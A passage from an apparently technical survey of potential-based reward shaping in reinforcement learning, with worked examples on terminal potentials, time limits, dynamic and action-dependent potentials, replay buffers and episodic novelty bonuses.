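| All the transition probabilities | any F whose average for each state and action matches that of a potential difference |
| The transition probabilities and the task reward | any F that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |

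Knowing that some moves are impossible can rule out the three-state counterexample. On a grid where the agent moves only up, down, left or right, no three squares are all next to each other, so there is never both a direct move and a two-step route between the same two squares. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that potential differences are often still the only safe choice. This holds when, wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Knowing that a task is a grid, but not where the walls are or how often the agent slips, therefore gives a designer no new safe shaping rewards. Other rewards can be safe when the condition fails. For example, if every state has only one action, there is only one policy, and any F is safe.

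Jenner and colleagues compare potential differences to conservative forces in physics, where the energy needed to move along a path depends only on its end points. Over an endless route, the discounted total of a potential difference depends only on the starting state. They also prove that, conversely, if all endless routes from any given state collect the same discounted total of F, then F must be a potential difference. Let W(s) be that total. A route that begins with a move to s′ collects F(s, a, s′) on the first step and γW(s′) afterwards, so W(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γW(s′). Rearranging gives the shaping formula with Φ = −W.

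A designer who knows the exact transition probabilities has more freedom, but only where outcomes are random. Grześ shows this with a linear program, a standard way of solving a known MDP. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of x(s, a) times the average reward for taking a in s. The discounted visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected discounted number of transitions into it.

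If F is a potential difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), each arrival in a state adds γ times its potential to the return, and each departure subtracts the potential. By the balance condition, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The shaping total therefore doesn't contain x, so the agent's behavior can't change it. In a discounted task, the terms don't cancel if F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ.

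The program uses only the average of F for each state and action. Grześ points out that F is harmless if this average is the same everywhere. Suppose a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips with probability 0.2. A reward of 1 for success and −4 for a slip averages 0, so it can't change the optimal policy, even if it is not a potential difference. But the probabilities have to be right. If the agent actually slips only 10% of the time, the average is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is a bonus for moving right.

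If the task reward is unknown, no other form of added reward F is guaranteed to preserve the optimum. Suppose two policies collect different average totals of F from some state, and the task reward is R = −F/2. The shaped reward is then F/2, the opposite of the task reward, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. The optimal policies can be the same only if every policy collects the same average total of F from that state. In the four-state layout, this rules out any bonus b for entering C, however small, because if the task gives a penalty of b/2 for entering C, adding b turns it into a reward of b/2.

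If the designer also knows the task reward, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them for a given MDP. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when action a is optimal under R. The numbers Ψ are the optimal values under the new reward.

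The plain side-room bonus passes this test when it is small. With b = 0.1 and Ψ equal to the original optimal values, going from S to C gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.829, which is below Ψ(S) = 0.9. At b = 0.171 the two values are equal, so going to C also becomes optimal and the test fails. Like the margin conditions, the test requires knowing a lot about the solution in advance.

Potential differences preserve more than the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βA(s, a)). Here A(s, a) is the action's optimal value minus the highest optimal value of any action in that state, and a larger β makes mistakes rarer. Adding potential differences leaves these probabilities unchanged, as does any change that keeps the average reward for each state and action the same. Only these two kinds of change, alone or combined,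 have this property. In the four-state task with β = 10, such an agent goes to C on about 15% of its visits to S. A bonus of 0.1 for entering C does not change the optimal policy but raises that share to about 33%.

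## What goes wrong where episodes end

In the proof that potential-based shaping never changes the optimum, the run goes on for ever and the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Real episodes stop. Grześ worked out what is left over when a run from s₀ stops after N steps, in state s_N. The potentials in between cancel as before, so

shaped return = true return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but γ^N Φ(s_N) can change which policy is optimal because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends. This term has the same effect as a bonus of γΦ(s_N) on the last step. For this reason, *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) limits the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy to infinite runs.

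Grześ gives an example with two goals, both one step away from a state with potential 0. Goal g₁ has reward 0 and potential 1000, and goal g₂ has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, entering g₁ gives the agent 1000γ and entering g₂ gives it 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers g₁ when γ > 10/99, or about 0.101. Discount factors in practice are nearly always far higher. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for g₁ and 109 for g₂.

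The 1999 theorem covers runs that never stop, so the example doesn't contradict it. If g₁ led only to itself and shaping continued there, the agent would receive γ × 1000 − 1000 on every later step. Discounted to the time of arrival, these rewards total −1000, which cancels the gain from entering. Training code stops the episode at the goal, so the agent never receives these negative rewards.

### Which repairs work

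In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed paying no shaping reward on the move into a goal. This fixes the one-step example, but the same problem occurs one state earlier. Suppose the agent must pass through an extra state just before each goal, with the same potential as that goal, so that both routes take two steps. The table gives returns at γ = 0.9.

| Treatment of the last step | Route to g₁ | Route to g₂ |
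|---|---|---|
| No shaping at all | 0 | 90 |
| Full shaping, goals keep their potentials | 810 | 98.1 |
| No shaping reward on the last move | 900 | 99 |
| Full shaping, goals have potential 0 | 0 | 90 |

Without a shaping reward on the last move, the agent keeps all the shaping reward it collected on the way to s, the last state before the goal. If the goal's potential is 0, the last move instead gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which cancels those earlier gains, or the earlier losses if the potentials fell along the way. The shaping rewards in every episode then total −Φ(s₀), wherever the episode ends.

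Skalse and colleagues reach the same condition by starting with reward changes that shift the return of every complete run by the same amount. They recover a state's potential as the difference between the old and new returns from that state onward. In a terminal state both returns are 0, so the potential must be 0 too. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the potential during training, the learning process doesn't guarantee a value of 0 at terminal states, so the designer has to impose it.

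Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential C is safe only without discounting. With γ = 1, the leftover term is C for every policy, provided that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Grześ derives this from a linear program in which the probabilities of ending in the goals sum to 1. With discounting, the leftover term is γ^N C, which depends on the episode's length N. In the earlier example, a goal worth 1 is 100 steps away, a ledge ends the episode in one step with no reward, and γ = 0.99. The goal's discounted value is about 0.37. A potential of C in both terminal states adds 0.99C to stepping off the ledge but only about 0.37C to reaching the goal, so the ledge is better once C exceeds about 0.59.

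Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can still make bad endings look attractive for a while. Potentials based on distance are usually negative, so the last move gives a positive shaping reward, −Φ(s), however the episode ends. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava that has one gap. Their potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway along, stepping into lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Lava is never optimal, because a fatal episode and a successful one have the same shaping total. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping. The terminal rule can't be the whole cause, because the rate was 29% with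 a potential that follows the same rule but is based on the shortest path around the lava.

### A constant reward is shaping with the wrong ending

A constant reward c on every step favours longer episodes if c is positive and shorter ones if c is negative. The episodic formula explains why. Give every state the potential Φ = c/(γ − 1). The shaping reward for any move is then

γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c.

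A constant reward of c per step is therefore potential-based shaping, except that the terminal state has potential c/(γ − 1) instead of 0. This difference adds −γ^N c/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that lasts N steps. The added term is a penalty for ending the episode when c is positive and a bonus when c is negative, and in both cases it shrinks the longer the agent waits.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses this equivalence to correct a claim in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022). The earlier paper stated that adding a constant b to every reward never changes the optimal policy, because it adds b/(1 − γ) to every action value. That is true only if the rewards never stop. Sun and colleagues supported the claim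 with a maze in which a negative constant helped the agent find the goal. But reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode early, so the maze was a poor test of the claim. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) contains a similar lemma, that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises all values by c. The lemma holds if every state has a successor, but it fails for terminal states, because their values stay at 0.

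The designer can repair a constant reward by replacing the last reward of c with c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c forever. In the four-state task with γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the unrepaired constant gives the straight route a return of 1.28 and endless looping a return of 2. With the repair, the straight route receives 0.2 on the first step and 1 + 2 on the second, for a return of 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9. This is 0.9 more than looping, the same difference as in the original task.

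Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of this repair before Grześ published his analysis. They wanted agents to start with optimistic estimates, which encourage exploration, so they added γ − 1 to every reward. This lowers all values by 1 in an endless task, which makes an initial estimate of zero optimistic. Because the negative rewards would push agents to end episodes quickly, they also added a final reward of γ^(T−k+1) − 1, where k is the number of steps taken and T the maximum. This equals the discounted sum of the penalties the agent would have received if the episode had run to its full length. Their experiments provide little evidence about the repair. In Freeway, the Atari game where their method clearly sped up learning, every episode lasts 8,195 steps, so the agent cannot end one early.

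### When a time limit cuts the episode off

With a time limit, almost any state can be the last one. Grześ's rule is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, whether the task ended or the limit cut it off. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The rule is correct for a learner that adds up only the rewards received before the cut-off.

A learner that bootstraps at the cut-off does count something afterwards, namely its estimate for the last state s′. Under shaping, the correct estimate is V(s′) − Φ(s′), so it already includes the deduction that the rest of the run would have made. If the potential of s′ stays in place, the target for the previous state s is

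r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s),

which is the right shaped value. If the designer sets Φ(s′) to 0 in the shaping reward, the deduction inside the estimate has nothing to cancel it, and the target is wrong by −γΦ(s′).

| What the learner does at the cut-off | Potential kept | Potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstraps from s′ | correct for a task that continues | target off by −γΦ(s′) |
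| Counts nothing after s′ | target off by +γΦ(s′) | correct for a task with a real deadline |

Grześ's rule and bootstrapping are therefore each correct alone, but combining them is an error. Pardo and colleagues showed that in a task with a real deadline, the agent also needs to know the time remaining. They recommend bootstrapping whenever something other than the task ends the episode, such as a training scheme that stops a run once the agent reaches familiar states. The potential should be kept in those cases too.

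The error can be large enough to keep an agent in a loop. Suppose the four-state task has a potential of −2 at C and 0 at all other states, with a limit of nine steps. An agent that walks back and forth from S enters C five times per episode, the fifth time on the last step. If the learner bootstraps there and the designer has zeroed the potential, the target for that move is too high by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Averaged over the five entries, this equals a bonus of 0.36 for entering C, about twice the 0.171 at which looping becomes optimal. An agent that loops will therefore keep preferring the loop. An agent that already walks straight to the goal is unaffected because it never reaches the time limit.

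Müller and Kudenko saw something like this in training. Like Grześ, they also set the potential to zero at truncations. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and a limit of 250 steps. To offset the step penalty, they shifted all non-terminal potentials down by about 20, which made the final shaping reward large and positive in much of the grid. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others got stuck, repeatedly stepping into an ordinary square where the limit had once cut off an episode. An agent that stays near such a square is likely to be there at the next cut-off too and collect the large reward again.

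Müller and Kudenko expect that the stuck agents would eventually find the goal with unlimited training, so the optimal policy may not have changed, and the agents may just have failed to find it. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off had almost no benefit, because the discount after 250 steps is about 0.000003. Keeping the potential would have changed the return from the start of the episode by less than a thousandth of a point.

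Khabibullaev and Dandekar do the opposite, setting the potential to 0 at the goal and in lava but keeping it at the time limit. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential, even if the learner doesn't bootstrap. This bound is low because the episodes are long. With a limit of 50 steps, it would be about 61%.

### A new equilibrium for two agents

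When several agents learn together, a terminal potential can change the Nash equilibria. Grześ demonstrates this with a two-move game in which two agents share their rewards. On the first move, only the first agent's choice matters. One option leads to a safe state, where the final reward is always 9. The other leads to a state where the agents must coordinate. They get 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The original game has equilibria that end with 10 and with 9. Failing to coordinate is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could have taken the safe option.

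Suppose the state that follows a failure to coordinate has potential M, every other state has potential 0, and the game stops after two moves. Without discounting, failing to coordinate is then worth M − 10. Once M exceeds 20, this is the best outcome for both agents and therefore an equilibrium. The two original outcomes stop being equilibria. If the agents are about to match, either one can do better by switching its action, and if they are heading for the safe reward, the first agent can do better by leaving that path. In an endless version of the game, the agents would lose that M when they left the failure state. Grześ notes that Lu, Schwartz and Givigi mentioned the need for a zero terminal potential in their proof for several agents but did not explain it.

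### Keeping the bias on purpose

Some methods, such as R-max, use the leftover term to guide exploration. R-max builds a model of the task from experience and plans as if every state it hasn't explored enough had the highest possible value. Its planned runs stop at the first such state, so the potentials of familiar states cancel and only those of unfamiliar states affect the plan. Grześ proves that the algorithm stays optimistic if these potentials are zero or positive and those of known terminal states are zero. A designer can therefore give promising unfamiliar states higher potentials. The preference for a state disappears once the algorithm has visited it enough times for it to become familiar.

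*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of ordinary training episodes, in tasks that give reward only at a goal. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode stops, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent got close or never moved. If the last state keeps its potential, an episode that ends nearer the goal has a higher return. The potentials come from solving a simplified version of the task. For example, the simplified version may use rooms in place of grid squares, and each square then gets the value of its room.

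When shaping changes which policy is optimal, training two learners on the same experience can remove the bias. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The other learns only from the true reward and provides the final policy. This second learner must use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that a different policy chose. If the first learner keeps trying every action in every state, the second converges to the optimal policy for the true reward, however misleading the potentials are.

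That guarantee applies to unlimited training. Cipollone and colleagues also bound how much true value the agent would lose by following the biased optimal policy, but the bound has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. At γ = 0.99, it multiplies the simplified model's errors by at least 20,000. No policy in these tasks can earn more than 1, so the bound is informative only when the simplified model is nearly perfect.

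In a grid of eight rooms, their agent learned noticeably faster than one whose potential was set to 0 at the end of each episode. It also learned the task when the simplified map contained passages that didn't exist, though more slowly. The comparison may understate how well unbiased shaping can do. The goal's potential is already 0 in this method, because no reward remains to be earned there, so the two agents differ only in episodes that the time limit cuts off. A learner that bootstraps at the limit can keep the potential without introducing bias, and setting it to 0 would be a mistake.

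## Potentials that depend on actions, time or the learner

The guarantee covers a potential that is a fixed function of the state. Learned signals rarely fit that description. A trainer's advice concerns actions, a value estimate changes during training, and a measure of novelty depends on everything the agent has done. Researchers have extended the theorem towards all of these cases, but each extension adds a condition that is easy to violate in code.

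### Advice about actions

A designer often knows which action is good in a state without knowing how good the state is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on both:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel along a run as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s₀, a₀). The agent doesn't choose its first state, but it does choose its first action. The shaped action values are

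Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a),

and the amount subtracted differs between actions. To recover the original optimum, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, and take the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

In the four-state task, suppose an adviser recommends going from S to M by setting Φ(S, M) = 0.5 and every other potential to 0.

| Action at S | True value | Potential | Shaped value | Shaped value plus potential |
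|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to M | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Go to C | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

An agent that takes the action with the highest shaped value goes to C, against the advice, because of when the rewards arrive. The agent receives the positive term on the move that brings it to S, if its next action will be M, and the deduction when it goes to M. When it chooses at S, only the deduction is still to come. The agent switches from M to C when the potential for M exceeds the potential for C by more than 0.171.

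The shaped values in the table assume that the agent adds the potential back at every later choice. If it never does, it may not settle on a policy. An agent that always goes to C values C at 0 and M at 0.4, so it switches to M. An agent that always goes to M values C at 0.729 and M at 0.4, so it switches back to C.

With the potential added back, the advice works as intended. All the estimates start at 0, so the agent first follows the potentials, and experience then corrects them. Bahrpeyma concludes that sound advice of this kind has to work through the choice of actions rather than the reward.

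### Potentials that change during training

Many programs build the potential while the agent learns, for instance from its own value estimates. Some researchers thought that such a potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. Their shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The departure term uses the old potential and the arrival term the new one. Writing Φ₁ for the potential at time 1, and so on, three steps give

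[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] = γ³Φ₃(s₃) − Φ₀(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once. Both times it has the value it had when the agent arrived, so it cancels even if the function changes later. If the potentials stay bounded, the sum over an infinite run is −Φ₀(s₀) for every policy, as with a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated the result with random potentials that never converge. The same argument shows that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria when several agents learn together.

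In episodic tasks, the potential must again be 0 at the end of each episode. The proof also requires an action-selection rule based on the differences between action values, as the usual rules are. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this theorem to keep revising its potential throughout training.

A changing potential can temporarily mislead the agent. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount only if the agent's estimates are equally up to date. Suppose the agent last updated its estimate for M when the potential of S was 0.5, and its estimate for C when that potential was 0. Its estimates are then 0.4 for M and 0.729 for C, so it goes to C, as it did with the action-dependent advice. Devlin and Kudenko show that a single agent's ranking of actions recovers under the standard conditions for convergence, which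 include trying every action again and again. Because the agent updates its estimates at different times, no choice of starting estimates can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, although starting estimates can exactly reproduce the effect of a fixed one.

### Old experience and new potentials

Many algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. The potential may have changed by the time the algorithm reuses a move, so the programmer has to decide whether to recompute the shaping reward. Suppose the potential of C was 0 when the agent recorded its moves and is 0.2 now, while every other potential stays at 0.

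| Terms recomputed | Reward for S to C | Reward for C to S | Discounted total for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.18 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Arrival only | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Departure only | 0 | −0.2 | −0.18 |

If the code recomputes only the arrival term, the loop earns 0.18. That is more than 0.171, so walking between S and C forever becomes optimal in the replayed data. In general, this mistake adds a bonus for entering each state, equal to γ times the rise in that state's potential since the agent recorded the move.

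Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recomputing both terms with the current potential, which gives ordinary fixed-potential shaping and is safe at that moment. But each revision of the potential changes the shaped values the learner has to learn, and the theorem does not establish whether the learner can adapt quickly enough.

Leaving the stored rewards unchanged can also cause an error, because a bootstrapping algorithm combines moves from different times. If it combines a recent move into C, with a reward of 0.18, and an old move out of C, with a reward of 0, the same loop appears profitable. This error fades if the potential settles and the buffer discards its old moves.

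### Turning any reward into a potential

Some advice is awkward to express as potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward for that move is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears. They wanted to let the expert write down any reward R†(s, a) and have a program find potentials that reproduce it.

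Their program learns Φ as a second set of action values alongside the main one, with −R† as its reward. Once these values have converged, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

Rearranged, this is

γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a),

so the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. For this to work while both sets of values are changing, Φ has to learn on a faster timescale than the main values.

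Since Φ depends on the action, the agent should have to add it back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this is unnecessary if Φ starts at 0, because the total shaping reward is minus the initial potential, −Φ₀(s, a). In their experiments, the learned potential sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid where the plain bonus had trapped the agent in a cycle, and on cart-pole it did better than the other shaping methods they tried.

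Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error, and Harutyunyan is one of the paper's authors. The total is −Φ₀(s, a) only for the first action of training. For a choice at a later time t, the sum starts from the potential at that time, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a),

and Φ_t is no longer 0. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the result, the method keeps the first action of a run optimal but not necessarily the later ones.

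The formula also shows that the uncorrected agent converges to the action values for the reward R + R†. Φ accumulates −R†, so the converged −Φ(s, a) is the total of the expert's reward that the agent can expect, and subtracting Φ adds this total to the action values. After convergence, the method is therefore equivalent to adding R† as a plain bonus, which it was meant to avoid. The good result on the grid is consistent with this. Φ starts at 0, so the agent receives the expert's reward only as Φ is learned, and the runs lasted 100 episodes, which may be too short to show what the agent would eventually learn.

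Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.3, and a bad expert gives 1 for every move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, finishing at once is worth 1. Stepping away, coming back and finishing is worth 1 + 0.3² = 1.09 if the expert's reward counts in full. Over 50 runs, the agent with the learned potential failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration at the start didn't help. An agent that added the current Φ_t back when choosing each action did converge.

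The correction also removed the benefit. When the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, because at first it avoided the actions the expert recommended. For example, if all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent takes an action for which the expert gives 1, Φ for that action falls to −0.1. The shaping reward for the move was 0, because both potentials in it were still 0, so Q′ stays at 0. The agent now compares Q′ + Φ = −0.1 for the recommended action with 0 for the others, and avoids it. The shaping reward makes up for this only later, and by then Φ has usually fallen further.

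The same team later proposed leaving the reward unchanged and biasing the choice of actions by an amount that fades to zero. Forbes and colleagues point out that the learned potential also has to converge, so the expert's reward must not change over time, which excludes most novelty bonuses.

### A guarantee about a larger state

A potential that depends on more than the current state can often be treated as a fixed potential on a larger state. For example, if the potential depends on the current step of a plan, the designer can include that step in the state, and the 1999 theorem then applies. Bahrpeyma uses this approach to work out what the theorem on changing potentials guarantees, and warns that a guarantee for the larger state does not automatically hold for the original task.

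Here is a case where the difference matters. In the four-state task, let the potential be 0 until the agent enters C during the current episode and 0.3 from then on, except at the goal, where it is 0. Entering C earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Each later step then costs 0.03, and the step into the goal costs 0.3. For the route S, C, S, M, G, the discounted shaping total is

0.27 − 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.81 × 0.03 − 0.729 × 0.3 = 0.

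The shaping is therefore harmless for an agent whose state records whether it has visited C. But suppose the agent keeps one value each for S and M, whatever happened earlier. If it nearly always goes straight to M, those values are about 0.9 and 1. When it tries C, it estimates the detour at 0.27 + 0.9 × (−0.03 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.972, which is more than 0.9, so it switches to C. This estimate leaves out most of the later deductions, because they occur in S and M after a visit to C, and the agent's values for S and M come almost entirely from episodes without such a visit.

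Bahrpeyma sorts potentials by what the enlarged state would have to contain.

| What the potential depends on | What the state must include | What follows for the original task |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | the time | a guarantee that a designer can check |
| A running summary, such as visit counts | the summary, if its next value depends only on the current state and summary | a guarantee if that assumption holds |
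| The learner's value estimates, policy or replay buffer | all of those quantities | none without a further proof |
| The whole history, with no adequate summary | the whole history | a statement about histories only |
| Information that arrived after the move | no enlargement works if only one term uses it | none |

The third row matters most in practice because it includes every potential computed from the agent's own value estimates. The enlarged state would have to contain all the learner's parameters, and a "policy" on that state would be a rule for choosing actions based on those parameters as well as the original state. A proof that the best such rule stays the best does little to help a designer predict which policy a particular algorithm will learn for the original states. Bahrpeyma presents this analysis as an interpretation of the theorem rather than a new theorem.

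### Potentials over the whole training history

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) deliberately uses the enlarged state. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state consists of the physical state and the full history of states, actions and rewards. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing and updates it with experience. A policy for this larger problem specifies how to act after any history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

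Their shaping reward uses a potential φ of the history h:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

They prove that this form always preserves the Bayes-optimal algorithms and that no other form does so for every problem. The proof follows the 1999 one, with histories in place of states.

Shaping that preserves the best learning algorithm does not guarantee that the learner finds the best policy, because the best algorithm may rationally stop exploring too soon. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with reliable food. In one case out of ten, a neighbouring bush is better, but going there uses energy. If the discount factor is low enough, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never checks the bush. When the bush is better, the caterpillar keeps a suboptimal policy for life, with or without such shaping.

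The theorem is most useful in meta-learning, where an outer program trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. In one test, each task gave the agent ten pulls on two levers, which paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, in random order. The added signal counted how often the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. Adding this count directly to the reward produced agents that stayed with that lever even when it was the worse one. Using the count as a potential instead made training faster, and the agents still reached the optimal strategy.

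For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good policy for one task, they prove a weaker result. Suppose the potential is bounded and never falls during training. Then for any ε > 0, there is a point in training after which any policy that maximises the shaped return has a true return less than ε below the best possible.

The proof uses the leftover term from episodic shaping. For an episode of N steps that starts at training step t,

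shaped return = true return − φ(h_t) + γ^N φ(h_{t+N}).

Shaping can favor one policy over another only through the last term. Because φ never falls and has an upper bound, it converges, so eventually no episode the agent runs raises it by ε or more. Any alternative policy ends its episode with a potential of at least φ(h_t), since φ can't fall. Shaping can therefore give the agent's policy an advantage of less than ε over any alternative, and the policy's true return can't be more than ε worse.

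The proof covers only policies that the agent runs. If the potential counts the levers the agent has tried, and the agent never tries the last one, the count converges, but a policy that pulls that lever could still earn a bonus. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training takes to reach the point where shaping no longer changes which policy is optimal. Before then, the optimal policy under the shaped reward can be far from the true optimum.

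Lidayan and colleagues tested a potential equal to the number of different levers tried, in a task where only one of 100 levers gives a reward. The agent tried more levers than an agent without the bonus and still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. Once it has tried all 100, the potential stays at 100, and with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 on every step. This cancels the reward of 10 for the right lever, but a constant penalty does not change which policy is optimal because the task never ends. With a bonus for varied behaviour that was not potential-based, the agent kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

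In an episodic task, the same penalty would favour ending the episode early, so the proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the program has to add, on the last step, all the shaping rewards the agent would have received in the rest of a full-length episode. The paper rejects cancelling the whole bonus when the episode ends, because what the agent has learned remains useful in later episodes.

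The method was tested on Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gather enough speed to reach a flag. The reward is −1 per step, for at most 200 steps. Adding a direct reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimum but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car loses the reward each time it rolls back. The largest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, almost never falls and can't exceed the width of the track. With that as the potential, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping, on average over ten runs.

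## Novelty bonuses that reset every episode

The potentials that Lidayan and colleagues tested measured how much the agent had explored. Most exploration methods instead add a novelty bonus directly to the reward, so the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Designers use these bonuses for tasks where random actions almost never reach a reward. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and opens doors while avoiding deadly obstacles. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

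### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that return

The simplest novelty bonus for entering a state is b/√n, where n is the number of visits so far, including the current one. A lifelong bonus counts visits over all of training, while an episodic bonus restarts the count with each episode. Many episodic bonuses give b only on the first visit in an episode.

Suppose the four-state task gives a bonus b only for entering the side room C. If only the first visit in each episode earns the bonus, one detour beats going straight to the goal whenever b exceeds 0.171, the same threshold as with a bonus on every visit. A second visit earns nothing, so the agent then goes to the goal, and its true return falls from 0.9 to 0.729. A larger b can't increase this loss, whereas a bonus on every visit can lead to endless looping. But the loss doesn't shrink over later episodes, because the bonus is restored in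 full at the start of each one.

With a lifelong bonus of 0.5/√n, the eighth visit to C earns 0.177 and the ninth earns 0.167, so from the ninth visit the detour no longer increases the shaped return. An agent that maximises each episode's shaped return makes all eight worthwhile visits in its first episode, for a true return of 0.167, and goes straight to the goal in every later episode. It loses 0.733 once, while the agent with the first-visit bonus loses 0.171 per episode and has lost more in total after five episodes.

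The true return lost to a first-visit bonus also grows with the number of places to visit. If there are ten side rooms like C and each gives a bonus above 0.171, the best plan visits all ten in every episode, and the true return drops to about 0.11. Most programs give the bonus for every state, which raises the threshold somewhat. In the original task, the straight route then collects bonuses for M and G, and a detour delays both, so the detour is worthwhile only when b exceeds about 0.268.

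To follow the best plan under an episodic bonus, the agent has to remember where it has been. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that novelty bonuses almost always fall outside the standard MDP framework, because they depend on more than the current move. Suppose only C has a first-visit bonus, of 0.5. If the agent can't remember whether it has visited C, its best policy goes there on about 51% of its visits to S, for a true return of about 0.75.

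### How E3B, NovelD and Never Give Up measure novelty

Counting fails when the agent rarely sees exactly the same thing twice. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, replaced the count with a method they call E3B. A neural network turns each observation into a vector φ(s). It learns to predict which action led from one observation to the next, so it tends to discard details that have nothing to do with the agent's actions. The bonus at step t is

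φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), where C = κI + the sum of φ(s_i)φ(s_i)ᵀ over earlier steps of the episode.

Here I is the identity matrix and κ is a positive constant that makes C invertible. The bonus is large when the new vector points in a direction that earlier vectors in the episode did not cover. If every state has its own coordinate and κ is 1, the n-th visit to a state in an episode gives a bonus of 1/n.

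NovelD, an earlier method, combines both kinds of novelty. For a move from s to s′ it pays

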